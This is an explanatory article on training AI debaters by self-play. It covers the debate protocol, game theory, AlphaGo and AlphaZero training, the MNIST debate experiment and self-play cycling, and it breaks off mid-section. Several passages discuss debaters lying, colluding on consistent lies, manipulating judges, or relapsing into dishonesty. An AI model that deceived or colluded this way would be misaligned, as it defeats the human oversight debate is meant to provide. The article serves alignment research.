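# Self-play in Go, chess and poker as the model for training AI debaters

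## The debate game and the case for training it by self-play

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, and the judge's verdict supplies the reward for training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers could already train systems on human approval, for example by having a person watch a simulated robot attempt a backflip and mark the better attempts. This approach fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also need checking, and so may any objection to that criticism. In debate, the two systems therefore keep challenging each other's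 statements until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

"AI Safety via Debate" proposes training debaters by self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves, because this method had produced very strong Go and chess programs. How strongly that success supports using self-play for debate depends on what kind of game debate is.

### The rules

In its simplest version the game has five steps.

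1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The reward is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and a win for one is a loss for the other.

The judge follows instructions in plain language, and Irving and colleagues suggest this one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Unlike opponents in a courtroom or a school debating contest, the debaters have no assigned sides, and each is free to agree with the other. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer, because a debater that has learned the game well should open with an answer that would survive the debate.

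The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the Alaskan summer. If Alice had switched her answer to Hawaii instead of raising the passport problem, she should lose, because Bali would then have been a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. That path represents the whole tree only if both debaters are good at finding the weakest point in the other's case.

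The case for training debaters by self-play rests on the central claim of "AI safety via debate" that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting prime numbers is a simple example. Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the false part, and after about twenty rounds a range of a million has shrunk to one number. Alice cannot save her lie at any point, and the judge only has to add and subtract until the last step, when he checks whether the remaining number is prime.

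Few questions that people care about can be divided this neatly. Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as an empirical question in each setting. Their evidence in 2018 was an experiment with images of handwritten digits and some informal games between people.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the vocabulary of games

Irving and colleagues call debate a zero-sum game and refer to its equilibria, but *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that they do not analyse the game formally. Kovařík and Carey supplied an early formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). "Zero-sum" and "equilibrium" are standard terms that can be explained with rock-paper-scissors alone.

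In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, so $u_2 = -u_1$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two players' scores. If one player always throws rock, the other's best response, meaning the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent, is to always throw paper, which wins every round. But always throwing paper is no safer than always throwing rock, since scissors beats it.

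A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each shape at random with equal probability. A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give the first player the same average score. This score is the value of the game, $v^*$, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Optimal play means using a strategy with the highest average score that can be guaranteed against every opponent. In two-player zero-sum games, a strategy is optimal exactly when it is part of an equilibrium.

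Optimal play need not be the most profitable play. Against "always rock", the equal mix only breaks even, while paper wins every round. What the equal mix offers is safety. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that safety, as the amount a best-responding opponent can win from it beyond the value of the game:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma_1) = v^* - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

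Here $\sigma_1$ is the strategy being evaluated, $u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ is its average score against an opponent's strategy $\sigma_2$, and the minimum is its score against the most damaging opponent. "Always rock" scores −1 against paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the worst possible. A player who throws rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors loses an average of 1/4 point per round to paper, so that strategy's exploitability is 1/4. The equal mix has an exploitability of 0.

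Self-play means training a system on games against current or earlier copies of itself. A system can learn to beat those copies without getting closer to optimal play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays rock draws every game against its copy. Once the copy happens to try paper, it wins, and training reinforces paper until both switch to it. The program now beats its earlier version, but its exploitability is still 1, because an opponent that always plays scissors would win every game.

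The vocabulary of game theory fits debate with small adjustments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets the first player's payoff to the probability that the judge accepts that player's case, and the second player's payoff to one minus that probability. The payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey model debate as two games, one inside the other. The debaters choose their opening answers simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, then argue in turns with every earlier statement visible, as in Go.

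The method relies on Alice having something to gain from exposing Bob, so the reward is zero-sum. If both debaters were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could collude and tell consistent lies, because nobody has a definition of honesty to check them against.

### A game of Go as a debate

Irving and colleagues explain their proposal through Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and the higher score at the end wins. A novice can ask for the best move in a position from AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Only someone roughly as strong as AlphaZero can judge the move directly, but the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, then ask for a counter to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues therefore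 describe AlphaZero as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge, and they say this gives them confidence that debate can reach superhuman performance.

The illustration shows how a weak judge can get information from players far stronger than himself. The side that opened with the best move may still lose through a blunder eighty moves later, so the final score is evidence about the opening move only if both sides played the rest well. The paper makes a similar point, that one game between strong players is evidence about the right move, even though the right move depends on the entire tree of possible games. The argument therefore depends on strong players, which training has to produce.

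Kovařík and Carey also treat a Go match as a debate, in which a player claims with every move that "my strategy is the better one". They group Go with solving a system of equations, as cases where anyone can establish who won and the most convincing answer is therefore the most accurate. They don't claim this for debates about which restaurant or immigration policy to choose, where a compelling lie may win.

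Debate resembles Go partly because AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, was one of the sources of the idea, as Irving recalled in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had been thinking about amplification, Christiano's earlier scheme, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier subquestions for an AI system to answer. He worried that it would be too inefficient to compete with less safe methods. He had also imagined one module to explain an AI system's answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on without end, which struck him as ridiculous. AlphaGo led him to consider having each module look for flaws in the previous one's output instead. That would make the process a zero-sum game, and machine learning had just proved very good at those. Irving therefore designed debate partly to be the kind of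 problem that game-playing programs already solved.

Go and debate are also linked more abstractly through complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory an algorithm needs to solve them. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that never errs, and they assume perfect debaters. Alice then wins a debate of two statements if there is a statement $x$ such that $H$ accepts her case for every possible reply $y$. Longer debates add more layers, so that there must be a statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debates of this form can settle every problem in PSPACE.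 Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns has the same structure, since a player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the final score is counted in that player's favor. A computer can search the tree of possible moves or statements one line at a time and remember little beyond the current line, so polynomial memory is enough even though the tree is exponentially large. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to master all of PSPACE. They argue that in theory a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve, so the remaining limits are the strength of the models and our ability to train them.

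### What has to be true

The step from Go to debate involves four separate claims, and success with one does little for the others.

Even a perfect training method will not produce honest debaters unless optimal play in the debate game is honest. Irving and colleagues hope that at every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, but Kovařík and Carey constructed cases in which this is false. Suppose that a debate is about whether an odd number of switches in a row are on. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater can reveal all but one of them. If even one switch stays hidden, the judge can only put the chances at one half. Either debater can keep the judge at one half by revealing nothing useful, because the opponent cannot reveal the whole row alone. The judge rewards answers close to his own final belief, so both debaters play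 optimally by answering "one half", even though the true answer is always yes or no.

Much of the later theory addresses this claim. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), theorists have focused on provably correct protocols, meaning rules for the debaters and the judge under which the right answer wins. Protocols differ in how strong an equilibrium they need to guarantee this. The paper presents a protocol that works for a dominant-strategy equilibrium, where each player's strategy is best whatever the opponent does.

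Self-play also has to find approximately optimal play, and training has to be stable once it gets there. The second claim is separate because debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty and then lose to the next dishonest debater that training produces. Theory has given these two claims much less attention. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that under doubly-efficient debate the debater with the correct answer can always expect the larger payoff, even with limited computing time, and they offer this as a justification for self-play. Their proof shows that the reward favors the correct answer, but not that training will get close to optimal play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes the literature for ignoring how to ensure that a model learns the correct function. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that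 accompanied the paper, had already acknowledged that self-play has worked well in practice for Go and other games but has no theoretical guarantees. The record of game-playing programs has most to offer on these two claims about training.

Finally, debaters have to end up about as strong as AI systems trained with no safety measures, or developers will have a reason to avoid the method. Arguing for an answer may take more capacity than knowing it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) infers from the successes of self-play in Go and in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft that training by debate "might be fairly competitive". That is reasonable for the learning algorithm, but the rules of Go determine the winner of each game automatically, whereas a human judge has to read each debate. Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict the judge's verdicts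 and using it to decide most debates, though they admit that competing with purely simulated environments may still be hard.

### The advantages of self-play

Irving and colleagues give two reasons for making debate a self-play game. One is that self-play creates its own curriculum. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, start out playing at random, so Alice only has to be better than random to beat Bob. As she improves, Bob faces a harder task and has to improve too. A beginner who met only experts would lose every game and learn very little. In self-play the opponent is always about the right strength, and nobody has to design a sequence of lessons. The argument carries over from Go to debate fairly well, except that the judge doesn't get stronger as the debaters do.

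The other reason is the existing research. Self-play had already produced impressive results in several games, and the authors also cite image generators that learn by competing against a second network trained to spot their fakes. If debate is a game of the same type, alignment researchers can use whatever people working on these systems discover, including any future theory of when competitive training converges.

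*AI safety via debate* also mentions that self-play keeps the debaters evenly matched, since both can run on the same network. Debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob is unable to refute. The order of speaking may still favour one side. Go compensates the second player with 6.5 extra points, and for debate the paper suggests simultaneous statements, or two debates on each question with the speaking order reversed in the second.

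The paper's list of games consists of Go, chess, shogi and Dota 2. Poker does not appear in either the original version of May 2018 or the revision of October 2018. Irving mentioned poker as a contrast in the Future of Life Institute interview of March 2019. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and he said the algorithms for such games are much more complicated and do not work as well. He liked debate because it was a two-player, zero-sum game with perfect information, in which nothing relevant is hidden from either player.

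Debate fits that description only loosely, because each debater sees everything its opponent has said but not what its opponent has computed. Irving and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information, and give this as one reason they refer to Nash equilibria rather than "optimal play". As a remedy, they suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computed on earlier turns, which would be rather like playing poker with the cards face up.

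## How Go and chess programs learn from their own games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, beat every earlier Go program without studying any human games. It used only the rules of Go, a search through possible continuations, and a neural network that learned from both. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in DeepMind's announcement that its developers wanted to do without human examples because human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems. Debate is meant for the same sort of problem, where nobody can supply the right answers for a model to imitate.

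### One training cycle

The network takes in a board position $s$ with its recent history and gives two outputs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write this as $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers. The output $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each possible move. The output $v$ forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). At the start $\theta$ is random, so both outputs are useless. Training then repeats the following cycle.

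1. In each position the program runs a tree search, which uses $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ to explore possible continuations and returns a better set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
2. The program plays a move according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The same program then moves for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
3. The rules of Go determine the winner. Each position in the game receives the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise.
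4. The training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ so that $\mathbf{p}$ comes closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ comes closer to $z$.

The new network then guides the search in the next games. Step 4 works by reducing a single quantity, the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z - v)^2$ is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, and it is smallest when the two are equal. The last term, weighted by a small constant $c$, keeps the numbers in $\theta$ from growing large, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

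A game of 200 moves yields 200 training examples. They share one result, but each has its own $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so the network learns from move preferences specific to each position as well as from who won.

### How the search chooses a move

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position once, and the search records that value for every move along the path. Older versions of this search estimated a position's value by playing random games from it to the end, but AlphaGo Zero used the network's forecast instead.

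For each move $a$ in a position $s$, the program stores the network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of visits $N(s,a)$, meaning how many simulations have passed through that move, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions those simulations reached. At every step a simulation follows the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

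Programmers call this rule PUCT. The bonus $U$ is large for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so the choice depends increasingly on $Q$. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations, so the square root is 4.

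| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | $U$ | $Q + U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network favoured A and most of the early simulations followed it, but B has led to better positions, so the next simulation follows B. If the position it reaches is worth 0.60, B's average rises to (5 × 0.30 + 0.60)/6 = 0.35. If the averages instead stayed at the values in the table, after 100 simulations A would have about 24 visits, B about 75 and C about 1.

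The search turns these visit counts into its recommendation, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ = (0.24, 0.75, 0.01). For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so it would play B three times out of four. After that, it always plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of the tree, so every legal move has some chance of being tried.

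Suppose the network forecast $v$ = 0.2 and the player goes on to win. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The middle term is 1.05, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.60 if $\mathbf{p}$ equaled $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training therefore raises the forecast and shifts probability from A to B. The next time a similar position comes up, the search will start with B.

### Why the search is a better teacher than the network

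The search checks the network's initial move probabilities by looking at the positions that follow. The network may overlook that a move loses a group of stones five moves later, but the loss is much easier to recognize once the stones are off the board, and the simulations carry that evaluation back to the original move. The network still makes errors in the later positions, but in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue that averaging over many positions tends to cancel them. The alpha-beta search in conventional chess programs instead looks for the best line against the best replies, so it can pass the largest single error back to the root.

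Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much the search adds to playing strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Their fully trained network had a rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search. Because search makes the program more than 2,000 points stronger, the moves it selects are very good examples for the network to learn from.

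The network also retains what it learns from search. Without any search, it came close to the 3,144 points of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had used search on 176 graphics processors to defeat a professional. As the network improves, the search that relies on it improves too, so the search stays stronger than the network alone and the network can keep learning from it. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between measuring how good a strategy is and improving it. The program measures its strategy by the results of finished games and improves it through search.

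Self-play produced a stronger Go player than training on human games did. The team trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from scratch. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect, though this result from one program doesn't prove that such training must stabilize. Human beginners learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

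### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

People often mention AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero together as successes of self-play, but the three programs used it quite differently.

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017 and 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 160,000 | None | None |
| Opponent in training | Randomly chosen earlier version | Copy of the best version so far | Copy of the latest version |
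| Search in training games | None | 1,600 simulations per move | 800 simulations per move |
| Self-play games | About 1.3 million for choosing moves, 30 million for evaluating positions | 4.9 million, then 29 million in a longer run | Chess 44 million, Go 21 million |
| Training time | About 3 weeks on human moves, 1 day of self-play, 1 week on evaluation | 3 days, then 40 days | Chess 9 hours; Go 34 hours (2017) or 13 days (2018) |

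*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo began by imitating people. Its developers trained a network on 28.4 million positions from online games between highly ranked players, until it could predict the human move in 57% of the positions held back for testing. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The network played complete games without search, and after each game the algorithm made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Its opponents came from a pool of earlier versions, and the current version was added to the pool every 500 updates. The pool made the network less likely to learn to beat only its latest self, as the rock-paper-scissors program did. After a day of this training, the network won more than 80% of its games against the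 version that only imitated people.

A separate network learned to evaluate positions. When the team trained it on whole human games, it memorised the results. Neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same winner, so each game provides limited information however many moves it has. The network's average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and kept one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234 respectively.

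AlphaGo used search only in real matches, where it combined this evaluation with fast simulated games. The search worked better when moves were suggested by the network trained to imitate human players than by the stronger network trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster, informal ones. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

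AlphaGo Zero used the search during training and dropped the human games and the pool of past opponents. The best network so far played both sides of every training game, and a new network replaced it only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. A version trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm with human data added and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

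AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and always played with its latest network. AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, because these changes don't affect the rules of Go. AlphaZero gave up this Go-specific method. To handle chess and shogi, it predicted an expected result that allows for draws. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one architecture could play all three games, since the strongest chess and shogi programs had relied on methods built for each game.

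In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program, at one minute per move, winning 28 and drawing 72. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer match of 1,000 games, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. This match is better evidence because the time limits and Stockfish's hardware were closer to championship conditions. The paper also reports that independent training runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on one lucky run. In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

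Still, a match shows only how a program does against one opponent, not how exploitable it is.

### What the training loop uses

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero needed no human examples, but they depended on four conveniences that board games supply.

- An exact simulator. The search has to know which position follows each move, and the programs had perfect knowledge of the rules. At 1,600 simulations per move, a 200-move game involves 320,000 simulations.
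- A free and exact final score. The result $z$ costs nothing to compute and is never wrong. Even Go needed a small adjustment here. Human scoring conventions are not well defined if play stops before the boundaries of each territory are settled, so AlphaGo Zero trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which avoid the problem.
- A limited set of legal moves. Go has 361 points and the option to pass, which makes at most 362 moves. AlphaZero's network has 4,672 outputs for chess moves, of which only about 35 are legal in a typical position. The network can give each move a probability and the search can compare them.
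- Millions of games. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games in nine hours amount to more than 1,300 games per second, which DeepMind produced on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors.

In debate, as in Go and chess, a program can work out the next position exactly. It adds the new statement to the transcript, and the turn-taking rules are simple. Scoring a debate is harder. If a person took ten minutes to judge each debate, judging as many debates as AlphaGo Zero played games in its first three days would take about 400 years of full-time work. A trained model of the judge is much faster, but its verdicts are not exact. There is also no useful limit on the number of possible statements. Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information.

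### Debates about handwritten digits

Irving, Christiano and Amodei built one debate game with all four conveniences, using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the image, but the judge does not. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels until the judge has seen four or six. Only pixels that are part of the digit count as legal moves, and a debater cannot change a pixel's value.

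The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. They kept it fixed during the debates because training it then would have required the correct labels, and debate is supposed to work where nobody has them.

In an example from OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues show the liar claiming that an image of a 5 is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which both digits share. The honest debater replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the judge correctly decides on 5. The researchers hoped that an image would usually contain more convincing evidence for the truth than for any lie.

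The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, with 10,000 rollouts per move. Each rollout ended with the judge's opinion of a complete set of pixels, which decided the result as the rules of Go would in a Go program. The search used a version of the PUCT rule from AlphaGo Zero. The researchers trained no network to suggest promising pixels, so the prior probability $P$ was the same for every pixel in the image.

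The experiment had two versions. In one, the liar commits to a wrong digit before the first pixel is revealed, and the judge decides which of the two claimed digits looks more likely. In the other, the liar doesn't commit to a digit, the judge chooses among all ten, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, no commitment | Debate, liar commits |
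|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures for the two debate versions are the honest side's win rates, averaged over who moved first. With four pixels, most of the improvement depends on making the liar commit to a wrong digit in advance. Otherwise, the liar can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels resemble and steer the judge towards it. This is a good reason for the rule that debaters state their answers before they argue.

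Comparing the last column with the first needs some care, because the judge chooses between two digits in a debate with commitment but among ten on its own. The test was harder than a choice between two suggests, since the researchers played a separate debate for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. However, the honest debater could choose new pixels to answer each lie. The debate without commitment allows a fairer comparison, and its gains are 11.5 and 15 percentage points.

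The honest side also did better when it moved second and so revealed the last pixel. With four pixels and no commitment, it won 68.4% of debates moving second but only 51.0% moving first, barely better than random pixels. With commitment, the gap narrowed, to 86.7% against 83.8%.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules of their game were the cause. An 8 contains most of the strokes of a 5, so the best rebuttal would be to show an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules let debaters show only inked pixels. If this explanation is right, the honest debaters lost some of these games because they could not present the decisive evidence.

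This experiment is often the first evidence that people cite for debate, but it supports less than its resemblance to AlphaGo Zero implies. It used a similar search but didn't train the debaters. Each debater searched every test image afresh with direct access to the judge, which Irving and colleagues describe as the limiting case of debaters that make no errors of generalisation. The result therefore supports the claim that strong play favours honesty for this judge and these images, but it doesn't show whether self-play would produce such debaters. The search also used six moves with 10,000 rollouts each, for nine lies and three repetitions per lie. That comes to about 1.6 million consultations of the judge for a single image, which a small classifier can manage but a person can't.

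The other large omission is evidence that a debater can fake. Pixels are always genuine, so a liar can mislead only by choosing which ones to show. In language, a debater can also invent a fact, misquote a document or describe something ambiguously. Irving and colleagues explored this informally with people as the debaters and judge. The debaters argued over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. They could say anything they liked, and each could reveal one genuine pixel. If one debater lied about a pixel's colour, the other could reveal it and win, so not revealing it counted as admitting that the claim was true. The honest debater tended to win, but the threat worked because the judge could rely completely on that one pixel, and many real disputes have no equivalent.

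### How training differs for language models

Reinforcement learning for language-model debaters usually uses self-play without tree search. The model writes both sides of a debate, a judge picks the winner, and the algorithm makes the winning side's statements more likely and the losing side's less likely. Among the Go programs, this most closely resembles AlphaGo's day of reinforcement learning in 2016, when a network that had started by imitating people improved by playing without search. It is less similar to AlphaGo Zero, the program to which OpenAI's announcement compared debate.

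The network produced by the 2016 stage won 85% of its games without any search against Pachi, an established program at the level of a good amateur. But AlphaGo's victory over a professional came from the full system with search, and AlphaGo Zero's much greater strength came from a network that had learned from search throughout its training. Citing AlphaGo Zero's results as evidence for training debaters without search therefore overstates the case.

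Adding the search back is difficult because the set of possible moves is open-ended. Even ten-word statements from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allow $10^{30}$ sequences. PUCT returns to the same moves many times and compares their averages, but with 1,600 simulations and $10^{30}$ candidates, almost every statement would get no visits. A program could sample a few dozen statements from the model and search among those, but then the search could never recommend an argument that the model had not already proposed. The search would also need to evaluate unfinished debates, which in practice means querying a judge model thousands of times and trusting its answers.

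Without search, a debater can learn only from the verdict on the whole transcript. AlphaGo Zero's network could learn that one move was a mistake even in a game it won, because $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ favored a different move in that position. A debater that wins with nine sound points and one false one receives the same reward for all ten. If opponents expose the false point and the judge notices, it should lose more often than it wins over many debates, and the algorithm can eventually distinguish it from the sound ones. AlphaGo had more than a million games over which to average out such accidents, and those games could be scored automatically.

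## When self-play reaches optimal play and when it goes in circles

Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value. John von Neumann proved this in 1928, in what is now called the minimax theorem:

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = v^*$$

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy, possibly a random mix, and the second player picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. Since the two sides are equal, neither player loses by committing first, and each has a strategy that guarantees the value against any opponent. A debate with a limit on the number and length of its statements has finitely many strategies, so the theorem applies if the judge's chance of choosing each debater depends only on the transcript.

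The theorem guarantees that optimal strategies exist, but not that a learning rule will find them. For a small game, a computer can tabulate the payoff for every pair of strategies and solve for the equilibrium directly. Even tic-tac-toe has too many strategies for this. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) counts more than $10^{567}$. Programs for larger games have to learn by playing, and how close they get to optimal play depends on both the learning rule and the game.

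### Fictitious play

In 1951, George Brown proposed fictitious play, one of the simplest learning rules. Each player assumes that the opponent will pick at random from all the moves they have made so far, and plays the best response to that mix.

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors follow this rule, both start with rock, and both break ties by switching to the shape that beats their last throw. After round 1, each has seen one rock, so both throw paper. Paper is still the best response to one rock and one paper, so both throw it again in round 3. The record is then one rock and two papers. Paper and scissors both earn an average of 1/3 against that record, so both players break the tie by switching to scissors.

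| Rounds | Both throw | Rocks, papers, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4–6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 7–9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 10–12 | Paper | 4, 5, 3 | 1/12 | 1 |
| 13–15 | Scissors | 4, 5, 6 | 1/15 | 1 |

After 300 rounds, each player has thrown 100 rocks, 101 papers and 99 scissors. A player who threw at random in those proportions would lose at most 1/300 of a point per round on average. But the throw in round 300 is paper, which always loses to an opponent who expects it. The average approaches one third each while the current strategy keeps cycling. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the average converges to optimal play in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but her theorem does not cover the latest strategy.

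Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker, also has its guarantee for the average strategy. But a deployed model is normally the latest strategy, because training leaves the developer with one final set of network weights. To deploy the average instead, the developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each debate, or train another network to imitate the whole collection. Averaging the weights themselves would not produce the average behaviour. A single language model can behave randomly, so one network could represent the equal mix, but training may never settle there.

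Plain self-play keeps even less of the past than fictitious play, because the opponent is only the latest copy. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that it implicitly assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors once training has moved from rock to paper to scissors, because scissors loses to rock.

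### How honest debaters could start lying again

Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play. They feared a relapse in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and lying wins again for a while. This is plausible because a debater who can expose lies and one who has lost the ability win equally often against an honest opponent, so training does not reward keeping it. The difference would show only against a liar, and by then there are no liars left to train against. Optimal play still requires the ability, since it has to hold up against every opponent.

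Alice may well relearn how to expose lies, and the debaters may be honest on average over the whole run. But if the developer stops training during a period when the debaters have gone back to lying, the resulting models will be dishonest.

Irving and colleagues describe a related tension when they discuss debaters that might manipulate the judge. It is safer if debaters stay honest throughout training, and also if debate can correct a sudden, large relapse into dishonesty. If debaters are safe only because they have not yet relapsed, the system probably won't be stable when they do.

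### Which games go in circles

AlphaZero played only its latest self and still became very strong, so some games must tolerate this kind of training better than others. Balduzzi and colleagues make the difference precise with a function $\phi(v, w)$, which gives the score of program $v$ against program $w$. In a transitive game, every program has a rating $f$, and the result is the difference between the ratings:

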